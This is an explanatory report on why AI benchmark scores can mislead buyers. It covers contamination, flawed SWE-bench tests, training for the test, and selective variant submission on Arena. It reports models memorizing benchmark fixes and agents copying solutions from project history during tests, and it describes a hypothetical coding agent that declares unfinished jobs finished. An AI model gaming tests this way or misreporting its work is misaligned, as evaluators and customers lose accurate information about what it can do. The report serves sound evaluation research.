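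METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes an experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The model passed the developers' automated tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its patches by hand and found none that the projects could have added to their code unchanged. All four reviewed patches that passed the developers' tests lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The staff estimated that a human could finish a passing patch in an average of 26 minutes, compared with the average of 1.3 hours that the original developers had spent on the tasks. An unacceptable patch could therefore still save time, though reviewing it would use up some of the savings.

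METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) followed with a larger comparison. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code, reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written to solve problems in SWE-bench Verified, along with 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted. They did not know whether a human or an AI had written a patch. They approved only 68% of the human patches, which shows how much such decisions vary, so METR divided each AI model's approval rate by 68%.

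After this adjustment, approval rates were on average 24 percentage points lower than the benchmark scores. About half of the patches that passed the automated tests would not have been merged. Some had poor style, while others broke other code or didn't fix the problem. GPT-5 wrote clearly worse code than Anthropic's models, which a buyer comparing only pass rates would not have seen.

If the same gap applied to the web shop's model, its 80% score would correspond to about 56% on METR's adjusted scale. But the gap may be smaller for current models, because the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had improved on its predecessor mainly in code quality. The agents also had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR's results are evidence against treating a pass rate as the share of work that a firm can use, but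 METR does not conclude that buyers should ignore benchmarks when comparing models.

More recent evidence comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), which presents data on how coding agents perform in the company's own research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model).

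Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that, at an 80% success rate, horizons estimated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's in-house figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam converted scores on Epoch AI's general index into METR horizons instead of using METR's measurements of the same models, and because in-house work may include tasks that are impossible as described. It is still plausible that, as Naam argues, the gap arises because benchmark designers prefer tasks that a program can grade, which tend to be tidier than ordinary work.

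Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR, in its latest tests, asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding whether a disputed refund is fair is more like these judgments than like passing a software test, so the retailer has less reason than the web shop to rely on a coding score.

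### Why the general factor leaves out disposition

The general factor summarizes the tests that go into it. The main benchmarks in Epoch AI's analysis cover subjects such as coding, mathematics, science and computer use, and none of them measures whether a model flatters people or admits its mistakes. The factor could predict those traits only if they rose or fell with capability. Some safety scores correlate with capability, but this can mean that the safety test partly measures capability.

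Desai and colleagues found no comparable common factor for good conduct. Rankings on benchmarks for the same safety concept often agreed only weakly, and some correlations were near or below zero. Because a concept such as bias may have several unrelated parts, the researchers don't take this as proof that the tests are bad. Some desirable traits also conflict, as models that refused more harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless ones too.

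Equally capable models can also behave differently. Two models that tied in Andon Labs' business competition, for example, handled refunds differently. Two coding agents could likewise each solve 400 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems and score 80%, even if one reported all 100 of its failures and the other declared every job finished. The benchmark would rank them equal, and a web shop that bought the second agent would discover the difference only when its customers ran into the bugs.

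## How far do leaked questions and training for the test distort scores?

The web shop's 80% has another weakness. SWE-bench Verified takes its problems from public software projects, where anyone can also read how the developers fixed them. A model that learned a fix during training can solve that problem and still be unable to fix a new bug. This is an example of contamination, which means a model's training data includes a benchmark's questions or answers, or close variants of them.

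### How test questions get into training data

The simplest way for test questions to leak is for a model's training data to include an exact copy. Developers train models on enormous amounts of text from the web, and *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how copies of a new benchmark soon spread to code repositories, forums and other datasets. Leaving out the original file is therefore not enough to keep the questions out of the training data.

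Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, one of the few capable models whose developers publish that data. They found that it contained at least 49.5% of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark, word for word. The Olmo team had used ZebraLogic to report the model's abilities and has since fixed the error.

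Paraphrases are harder to spot. One exercise in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python programs, is to write a function that flattens a nested list. Olmo's training data include a function that does the same thing with a different name and different code. The two texts have few words in common, but a model that has learned one can write the other.

Answers can also leak without the questions, for example when a project's release notes or an online discussion explain how someone fixed a bug. A new model trained on an older model's output may learn test material that the older model had memorized.

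Finally, developers may deliberately train models on tasks that resemble the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish this from leakage and do not consider it malpractice. A model trained to fix Python bugs may well be better at fixing the web shop's Python bugs. But differences in how much models have trained on such tasks still distort comparisons between them.

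### How testers detect contamination

A developer can search its training data for passages that also occur in a benchmark. For GPT-3, OpenAI looked for sequences of 13 words that appeared in both. Such filters miss most paraphrases. Spiesberger and colleagues applied the published filters for GPT-3, GPT-4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Olmo 3 to the paraphrased pairs they had found, and no filter removed more than 6.5% of the pairs.

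Some developers search more thoroughly. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks to find exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meanings. But outsiders can't repeat such a search without the training data. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found in *Position* that most models come with no public figures on how much their training data overlap with the tests.

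A tester without access to a model's training data can compare the model's score on the published questions with its score on paraphrased or newly written ones. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison for GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school math problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Annotators wrote 2,108 new problems without help from language models, and the 1,205 that passed several rounds of checks became GSM1k.

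The comparison works only if both sets are equally hard, so the researchers tested that. They asked people to pick out the one new problem among five, and 21.8% of the answers were right, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Other participants solved an average of 4.1 old problems in 15 minutes and 4.4 new ones in the same amount of time. Two models trained on text from before GSM8K's release scored about the same on both sets.

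Accuracy dropped by up to 8% on the new problems, and the Phi and Mistral families did consistently worse. The leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may have been good enough at arithmetic not to need memorized answers. The researchers leaned toward the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop and the company was unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Even models with inflated scores had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2's accuracy fell by 6%, but it still solved more than half of the new problems.

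Testing a model on new questions in the same style can reveal memorized answers, but not practice on that style. A developer who trains a model on a million school arithmetic problems will raise its scores on both GSM8K and GSM1k.

Comparing questions within a benchmark is less reliable. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a 2024 paper that found gaps of 32% to 62.5% between models' performance on the coding problems most and least similar to their training data. Differences in difficulty may explain some of that gap. Spiesberger and colleagues were more likely to find duplicates of easy problems from the programming site CodeForces in Olmo's data than duplicates of hard ones, and models would do better on easy problems anyway.

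### What went wrong with SWE-bench

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 to repair the original SWE-bench, in which many problems had vague descriptions or tests that rejected correct fixes. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the original problems, with three engineers assigned to each, and OpenAI kept 500.

Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems, or 27.6% of the benchmark, that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

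That percentage applies only to the audited problems, which OpenAI chose because a model had struggled with them. OpenAI found flaws in 82 problems, about 16% of the full benchmark. A model that failed all 82 and solved everything else would score 83.6%, so the flaws may explain part of the slowdown.

In 49 of the flawed problems, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a working fix that gives the function another name fails. In another 26, the tests checked for behavior that the description didn't ask for. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests also check the fixes for two others.

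OpenAI also found that models had memorized some of the fixes. Its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning included roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem. All three reproduced some fixes or descriptions, and Gemini did so for one problem when given little more than the problem's identification number. These are selected examples, and OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points memorization added to any model's score.

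OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. OpenAI had found some contamination in Pro too, but less than in Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. The best score on Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

In July, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation as well. An automated filter had flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated the share at about 30%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole benchmark, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. OpenAI's estimate is higher partly because it also counted tasks whose tests were too easy to pass. Excluding the tasks where that was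 the main fault lowers the 27.4% to roughly 23% and the 34.1% to roughly 25%.

The faults in the two benchmarks push scores in opposite directions.

| Fault | Effect on the score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require an unstated detail | Lowers it | A fix fails because of a function's name |
| Tests check unrequested behavior | Lowers it | The description covers one bug and the tests cover three |
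| Tests check too little | Raises it | An incomplete fix passes |
| The model remembers the fix | Raises it | Gemini 3 Flash recites a fix from Verified |
| The agent looks up the fix during the test | Raises it | An agent copies it from the project's history |

Faulty tests and leaked solutions can also compound each other. A test that accepts only one function name fails a capable model that uses another, but passes a model that has memorized the original. If about 30% of Pro's tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, whether through lax tests, lucky guesses, memorization or copying.

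Copying an answer during the test inflates the score in the same way as contamination, even though the answer was never in the training data. When Cursor, a coding tool company, blocked access to the internet and to the projects' history, Claude Opus 4.8's score on Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had removed Pro from its coding index in June because of such copying. After Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with a different benchmark, OpenAI's Codex agent running GPT-5.5 rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.8, which scored 73. The new benchmark had different tasks, so copying may explain only part of the change.

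Developers knew about the issue when they published their scores. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI reported evidence of memorization on Pro on its launch page for GPT-5.5, and Anthropic said on its page for Claude Opus 4.7 that its checks had flagged some problems in both Pro and Verified. Ganhotra proposes that every published score come with an audit trail that includes the reviewers' findings, any unstated requirements in the tests, the tester's handling of leaks, and a second score on any cleaner part of the benchmark. OpenAI didn't publish task-by-task results for either audit, so the web shop can't recalculate its model's 80% score without the flawed problems.

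### How much paraphrases raise scores

Spiesberger and colleagues measured how common paraphrased test questions are in training data and how they affect scores. They searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data (the material used in the later stages of training) and a 1% sample of the web text and other material from the earlier stage. They used a program to find the passages closest in meaning to each test question, then a language model to classify a pair as duplicates if learning to solve one would be enough to solve the other. They found at least one duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 76% of the CodeForces problems. The true share for CodeForces is probably higher, because the classifier missed more duplicates than it wrongly reported and the researchers did not search most of the early training data.

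The researchers then trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a benchmark's questions and tested it on both halves. On MuSR, a set of short mysteries and other reasoning problems, accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both halves, even though the model had seen no duplicates of the questions in one of them. Its score on a different set of detective stories hardly changed. The researchers call this shallow generalization, meaning that the model gets better at the benchmark's kind of question but not at related tasks.

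The other benchmarks support this less clearly. On ZebraLogic, paraphrased duplicates barely helped, and one combination of changes lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. On MBPP, the duplicates raised accuracy on the unseen half by about 7 points, but they also raised the score on another coding benchmark from 55% to 67%, which suggests the model had learned something more general about programming. The detective stories are also a weak comparison, because Olmo 3 scored near chance on them from the start.

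A further experiment used a more realistic number of duplicates. The researchers estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP question. They applied that rate to MuSR, which had no natural duplicates in Olmo's data, by training three small models on 10,000 examples that included four duplicates for each of 125 MuSR questions. Accuracy on the other half of MuSR was 10 to 11 points higher than after training without duplicates. But duplicating 125 questions at once meant that 5% of the training examples came from the benchmark, and for Olmo 3, part of the difference arose because the model trained without duplicates got worse. The experiment shows that a few paraphrases per question can affect scores, but it doesn't measure how far today's leading models' scores are inflated.

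### Does contamination change the ranking?

*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) tests whether contamination puts the wrong model on top. It uses existing results for 47 public models, including Llama 2 and 3, Mistral, Qwen1.5 and Phi-3, on 3,691 questions from four benchmarks: ARC (school science), GSM8K, HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) and MMLU (general knowledge). Each model had answered every question in its original wording and in a paraphrase. A model that had memorized the original should do worse on the paraphrase.

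The models ranked almost identically on the original questions and on paraphrases of them, with a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. The correlation was 0.972 when newly written questions replaced the paraphrases. Only 3 of 188 combinations of model and benchmark showed an unusual advantage on the original questions in both comparisons. The largest was Qwen1.5-110B-Chat's advantage on GSM8K, which was 16 points over the paraphrases and 6 points over the new questions.

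To check that their method could find contamination, Xiao and Cheng also tested it on small Llama 2 models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. They measured an average inflation of 19 points, compared with about zero for models trained only on a benchmark's legitimate practice questions. One of the contaminated models dropped 17 places on GSM8K when the questions were paraphrased.

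The result is good evidence that memorized wording did not determine the order of these older, downloadable models. It is weaker evidence about a buyer's shortlist in late 2026, because none of the models was a leading closed one and the tests were much easier than current coding benchmarks. Even with a correlation near 1 across 47 models of very different strength, the top few could still swap places.

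The data don't fully support the first half of the title. The method measures each model's advantage relative to the others, so it cannot detect inflation shared by all 47. It would give the same result whether the models had little contamination or were all contaminated equally. Xiao and Cheng rely on earlier research for the claim that scores are inflated.

The two papers contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Xiao and Cheng treat a paraphrase as a clean question, while Spiesberger and colleagues show that training on paraphrases can raise a score. A model trained that way would do equally well on the original and paraphrased questions, so Xiao and Cheng's check would miss it. Newly written questions would catch some of these models, and did catch those that researchers had deliberately trained on paraphrases. But if training has made a model better at a benchmark's whole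 style of question, it will also do better on new questions in that style. The ranking of the 47 models could therefore still partly reflect how much their developers had trained them for these kinds of tests.

Inflated scores can matter to a buyer even when they rank the models correctly. Suppose the web shop needs a model that can fix at least 75% of its bugs, and an uncontaminated test would give the following true accuracies (all numbers are invented).

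| | True accuracy | Score if both gain 8 points | Score if A gains 2 and B gains 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 72% | 80% | 74% |
| Model B | 68% | 76% | 78% |

If both scores are inflated equally, the shop correctly sees that A is better, but both models appear to meet its requirement when neither does. If it buys A, 28 repairs in 100 will fail instead of the 20 it planned for. If the inflation is unequal, the shop rejects A for missing the requirement and buys B, which fails on 32 repairs in 100.

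### Why developers train for the test

Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, use game theory to ask when developers would stop training for a benchmark. In their game, a developer's payoff is the reward for its rank minus the cost of training for the test. They assume that a better model always scores higher after the same amount of this training, that each further bit of training helps less, and that catching up with a better model gets no easier at higher scores.

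A developer has reason to train for the test when overtaking the next model costs less than the higher rank is worth. Suppose the developer in second place could take first by spending $1 million on such training, and first place is worth $5 million more than second. That developer will spend the money. The leader can respond by training for the test too, until overtaking it would cost more than $5 million and the rival gives up. But the leader can then save money by cutting back, which makes overtaking it worthwhile again.

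Chen and colleagues prove that in such cases there is no Nash equilibrium, meaning that whatever the developers choose, at least one of them would gain by changing its choice. When an equilibrium does exist, no developer trains for the test and the models rank in order of true quality. The race is most likely when models' scores are close together, as they are on saturated benchmarks and very hard ones.

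*Gaperon* (2025), a report on a set of French-English language models, describes a different game, in which a developer's benefit grows smoothly with how much more benchmark data it trains on than the average developer. Training on this data also has downsides, including possible harm to the model's general abilities. If the downsides outweigh the benefit, no developer trains on the data. Otherwise, all developers may settle on using the same amount, which would preserve the ranking but inflate every score. Which game is more realistic depends partly on whether buyers reward first place or a good score.

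### Tuning every model before the test

Chen and colleagues study a remedy called tune-before-test, in which the tester gives every model the same additional training on material from the benchmark before testing it. Models already trained for the benchmark gain little from this, so the others catch up. After that, further training improves scores so little that a developer would need a lot of it to overtake a better model.

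They tried this with five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model on WinoGrande, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to. Without prior tuning by the tester, a model would need only 18 steps of extra training, or 144 examples, to overtake the next larger one. If the tester first tuned every model for 3,000 steps, it would need another 384,668 steps, or about 3 million examples. They calculated the second figure from curves fitted to the first 3,000 steps, so it is much less certain than its precision suggests. They also assumed that larger Qwen models were better and had received similar earlier training.

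The method may also make different benchmarks agree more. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) compared 61 models on 24 benchmarks. Under ordinary testing, the average rank correlation between benchmarks (Kendall's tau) was 0.52, which means that two benchmarks put a pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time. Tuning the models before testing made the rankings more consistent.

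Tune-before-test has practical drawbacks. The tester has to pay to train every model, get the developer's permission to train a closed one, and find suitable training material, although *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a version that doesn't need a separate training set. The score also describes a model that the buyer won't receive. That score is useful to a firm that plans to train the model on its own data, but the web shop would use the model as sold and needs to know how it performs without the extra training.

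### Private and renewed tests

A tester can instead keep the questions secret. This prevents copies from spreading across the web, but the questions may still reach the developer. To test closed models on GSM1k, Zhang, Da and colleagues had to send the problems to the developers' servers and rely on the developers not to train on them. The researchers held back a few problems in case any leaked.

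Outsiders also can't check secret questions for the kinds of flaws that OpenAI found in SWE-bench, and they may not know who has access. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) says OpenAI funded Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark FrontierMath under an agreement to keep the partnership secret until OpenAI released its o3 model. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the questions. A buyer would have had no practical way to learn about this promise or check whether OpenAI had kept it.

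Good private material is also expensive, which can keep a test small. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tests agents on private code licensed from companies, including billing and tax software. This code is closer to the web shop's work than an open-source library is, but the benchmark has only ten tasks. Running each task several times shows how consistent an agent is on those ten, but gives little information about how it would perform on others.

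Test makers can also replace questions regularly, since a model can't have memorized a question that didn't exist when its developer trained it. Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, collect newly published articles, fiction and code, and measure how well models predict the text. They used 7,000 samples from July 2026 to compare 80 models. They note that recent material doesn't guarantee a clean test, because it can repeat older material. Their test also covers base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, so its results are weak evidence of how well a finished assistant would serve customers.

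Renewing a benchmark can also separate models whose scores have bunched together. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gave the company's coding benchmark harder, more varied tasks and stricter grading. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped from 54.6% to 45.5% and Gemini 4 Argon from 47.5% to 26.3%, so the gap between them grew from 7 points to 19. Harder tasks and stricter grading can lower scores on their own, so the drops don't measure contamination.

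Al-Lawati and colleagues want to avoid having to keep test questions secret or constantly replace them. They propose publishing each question only as the internal numbers a model computes while reading it. A model could answer from those numbers, but developers couldn't use them for ordinary training, which requires text. But different models compute different numbers, so testers would first need a reliable way to translate the questions from one model to another.

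## What does a developer gain by choosing which models to submit?

Arena's users keep writing new prompts, so a developer can't simply memorize the test. But it can enter several versions of a model, see how voters like each one, and publish only the best result. This selective submission can raise a published score even if every vote is honest and Arena counts the votes correctly.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated how common the practice was on Arena and how much it helped, using 2 million battles and ranking data for 243 models from 42 developers. The lead authors worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on Arena, and began the study after noticing that one of these models appeared in fewer battles than closed competitors did. They therefore had a stake in the result, and Arena also had a stake when it replied to the study.

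### Private variants before a launch

Arena's published data excludes battles with private variants, so Singh and colleagues collected 5,864 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. On the main text ranking, they identified 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They found another 16 from Meta on the ranking for image tasks, for a total of 43. Some attributions may be wrong, because models sometimes misidentify their maker. The count also covers only three months, so it probably understates testing by developers that weren't about to launch a model.

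The researchers suspect that the practice is older. A Google model took first place on the leaderboard on November 14, 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on the 20th, and a different Google model took first place on the 21st. Developing a new model takes much longer than a week, so Google had probably been testing several at once.

Singh and colleagues describe private testing as an unstated privilege of a few companies. Arena replied that any developer could test as many variants as Arena had capacity for, and that large companies submit more because they build more. It said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Its rules for unreleased models had been public since March 2024, but in the same reply Arena promised that a future version would state explicitly that everyone may test multiple variants. A small laboratory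 that read the earlier rules may well not have known that it could test several.

### Two live tests

In March 2025, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena they were identical. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. The researchers also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better than the other on some benchmarks. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

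Arena objected that the paper left out the confidence intervals. It gives the identical copies' scores as 1,069 ± 27 and 1,054, with a margin of 18 points on one side and 22 on the other. With these margins, two identical models would be at least 17 points apart about a third of the time, so Arena is right that the test doesn't show the same model getting substantially different scores. If the larger models' margins were similar, chance would produce a 38-point gap only about 3% of the time, so voters probably preferred one of those two versions.

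Overlapping intervals don't refute the paper's main argument, though. A developer that can pick the higher of two scores gains even if they differ only by chance, and it gains more when the intervals are wider.

### How much the best of several scores exceeds the average

Suppose a developer tests *N* variants whose scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. The probability that one draw lies less than *z* standard deviations above the mean is Φ(*z*). The probability that all *N* do is Φ(*z*)<sup>*N*</sup>, which is smaller, so the best draw tends to be higher than a typical one. Adding up the difference between the two probabilities over all values of *z* gives the expected gain:

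E[best] − *μ* = *σ* ∫ [Φ(*z*) − Φ(*z*)<sup>*N*</sup>] d*z*

The integral depends only on the number of variants. The table shows its value and the gain in points for two values of *σ*.

| Variants tested | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Gain if *σ* is 5 points | Gain if *σ* is 25 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 3 | 14 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8 | 38 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 9 | 47 |
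| 27 | 2.00 | 10 | 50 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11 | 56 |

The first few variants help most, so going from 2 to 10 adds more than going from 10 to 50. The spread between variants matters more than their number. Arena and its critics disagree mostly about that spread.

Singh and colleagues simulated the gain by drawing scores from a normal distribution with a mean of 1,200. The second version of their paper, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, gives two different results for the same chart. The main text reports a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants, while an appendix reports 50 points for 20 variants. By the formula above, the first result requires a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27, so they can't both describe one simulation. The final version appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but neither its abstract nor the slides by Singh and colleagues give a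 size for the gain.

Arena correctly replied that the researchers had picked the variance arbitrarily, so the 100 points had nothing to do with Arena. The researchers could have estimated the variance from the scores of real private variants, but only Arena and the developers have those scores, and a single pair of Aya models is far too few for an estimate.

Arena ran its own simulation, using real Arena data, of 50 identical variants tested with 3,000 votes each. The best score was about 11 points too high, which fits a standard deviation of 5 points. For the same number of votes, Singh and colleagues calculate a slightly larger standard deviation of 6.3 points and a gain of 17.7 points. But they use an approximation, √(2 ln *N*), that is accurate only when the number of variants, *N*, is very large. Using the exact value for 50 variants lowers their gain to about 14 points, close to Arena's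 figure.

A model with an 11-point lead over another wins fewer than 52 in 100 votes between them, a difference few users would notice. But 11 points can move a model up several places on Arena, where many models have similar scores.

### Luck fades, but real differences last

The 11-point error comes from luck in which votes arrived, so new votes reduce it. If Arena keeps the 3,000 original votes in its calculation, the error shrinks to about 7 points after 2,000 new votes and to about 1 point after 27,000.

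Choosing the best variant produces a lasting gain when the variants really differ. At the end of training, a developer usually has several candidates trained in slightly different ways, and voters may consistently prefer one of them. If the candidates' true scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, the best of 20 is expected to be about 47 points above their average, and that lead will persist as new votes come in. If the measured scores also contain noise with a standard deviation of 5 points, the expected gain is about 48 points at first, of which about 46 are permanent.

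In *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the simulation, Arena accuses the researchers of confusing these two effects. Arena treats the bias from luck as negligible and argues that part of a benchmark's purpose is to help developers find their best model. Arena has the better statistical case, because if the developer releases the variant that voters preferred, that variant's high score accurately measures how much voters like it.

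Singh and colleagues answer in an appendix that their simulation was about variants that really differ, which they consider the realistic case. They object to developers having unequal opportunities to choose among variants. In another simulation, a developer with a weaker set of models ranked above its rival when it could choose the best of several and the rival submitted only one. This misleads a buyer who takes the ranking as evidence of which company builds better models in general, but not one who wants the model that Arena's voters like best, since that model is the one on sale.

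The benefit to a buyer also depends on how closely its preferences match the voters'. Suppose the retailer from the earlier sections could score all 20 variants on how well they serve its own customers, using a scale with the same 25-point spread. If *r* is the correlation between the retailer's scores and the voters' scores, picking the voters' favorite improves the retailer's result by *r* × 47 points on average. The retailer gains an average of 47 points if the correlation is 1, 14 points if it is 0.3, and nothing if it is zero, although the published score is 47 points higher in every case. The correlation could be negative, for instance if voters like long answers that annoy the retailer's customers.

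The Decoder reports one such mismatch. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI engineer, became suspicious when a Gemini model ranked far ahead of the rest on Arena but did worse than its rank suggested when he used it himself. Claude 3.5, which he found one of the strongest models for everyday work, ranked much lower. His experience shows that a knowledgeable buyer's preferences can differ from the voters', though one person's experience can't show that the ranking was wrong.

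Arena first responded publicly that it publishes a score only for the model the developer releases. Willison found this disappointing because it didn't address the developer's freedom to choose that model after seeing all the scores. He proposed a footnote to the top score giving the number of variants the developer had tested and their results, which would be useful to a buyer. If all 27 variants scored close to the winner, the developer probably has a strong family of models, but if the winner was far ahead, its tuning for voters' tastes probably mattered more.

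### Battles as a source of training data

Testing on Arena also gives a developer prompts to train on. When a battle includes its model, the user's prompt goes to whoever runs that model, so a developer that hosts its own models can collect every prompt sent to them. A developer whose models run on another company's servers often has to rely on public data or ask Arena for 20% of the data on its models. Developers can collect more prompts by testing more variants; when Cohere ran three variants instead of one, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

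Singh and colleagues estimate that Google's models received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI's received 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7% and 41 models with fully open-source licenses received 8.8%. Arena objected that the 8.8% left out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma, and that its own statistics put the share of open models at 40.9%. That is close to the combined 38.5% for the two groups in the second version of the paper. By the paper's estimates, Google and OpenAI together received slightly more data than all 124 open models combined.

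The inequality comes partly from how often Arena shows each model. Google and OpenAI each had a model that appeared in 34% of the battles the researchers sampled on its busiest day, while no model from the startup Reka ever exceeded 3.3%. Arena says it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give users a better experience. The comparison also favors developers with many models, because the researchers took each company's highest daily rate from samples of about 150 battles a day. This again picks the best of several noisy results, but it can't explain a tenfold difference.

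Past prompts are useful because users repeat themselves and each other. Among 197,217 one-turn conversations with Cohere's models, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 came up again word for word in January 2025, or 9% including close paraphrases. A developer with plenty of recent prompts has a fair idea of what next month's voters will ask.

To find out how much such data could help, the researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model in the same way, except that 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples came from Arena battles. They tested each copy on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts that Arena's researchers had selected from users' submissions. GPT-4o judged the answers against those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

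| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, which is the 112% gain in the paper's abstract. If human voters had produced the same win rates, the improvement would equal about 200 points on Arena's scale.

Arena replied that no human had voted in this experiment. ArenaHard is a fixed set of questions, with answers judged by a language model, so the result doesn't show a 112% gain on Arena itself. The researchers had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings correlated at 98.6% with Arena's. But that correlation was measured across models trained in many different ways, and it may not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena data. The conference version of the abstract is more precise and states that the gain was on ArenaHard.

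Singh and colleagues take the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the improvement was specific to Arena. That is possible, but MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions, and practice at answering chat prompts would teach a model few new facts. A better check would have used open-ended requests from somewhere else, such as the retailer's support tickets. The experiment also started with a small model that lost three-quarters of its comparisons, and a leading model has less room for improvement.

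### Models that disappear from battles

A model that Arena stops showing can keep its old score, but it collects no new votes or prompts. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had taken part in almost no battles between March 3 and April 23, 2025, though Arena's public code listed only 47 models as retired. Open models were somewhat more likely to be officially retired or inactive, at 88% for open-weight models and 89% for open-source ones, compared with 80% for proprietary ones.

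Removing models can distort a ranking if users' prompts change over time. The researchers demonstrated this in a simulation with four imaginary models and two kinds of task. Model D lost most of its battles on the first kind but beat models B and C at least 80% of the time on the second. When D stayed in for all 2,000 battles, its later wins counted towards its ranking. When the researchers removed it halfway through, just as the second kind of task became common, D ended up too low and B and C too high. They invented the win rates, so the simulation doesn't show how much removals have affected Arena's actual ranking. They did find that the share of Arena prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A retired model's old score may therefore be a poor predictor of how it would do with today's users.

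### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

The Llama 4 Maverick model that Meta released in April 2025 was not the one with the high score, which is a more basic problem than picking the luckiest or most popular variant.

Meta announced an Arena score of 1,417 for an "experimental chat version" of Maverick (quoted in Willison, 2025). The score put it in second place, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Tech Edition (2025), Meta's Llama website described the tested version as optimized for conversation. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that testers then noticed it differed from the model people could download.

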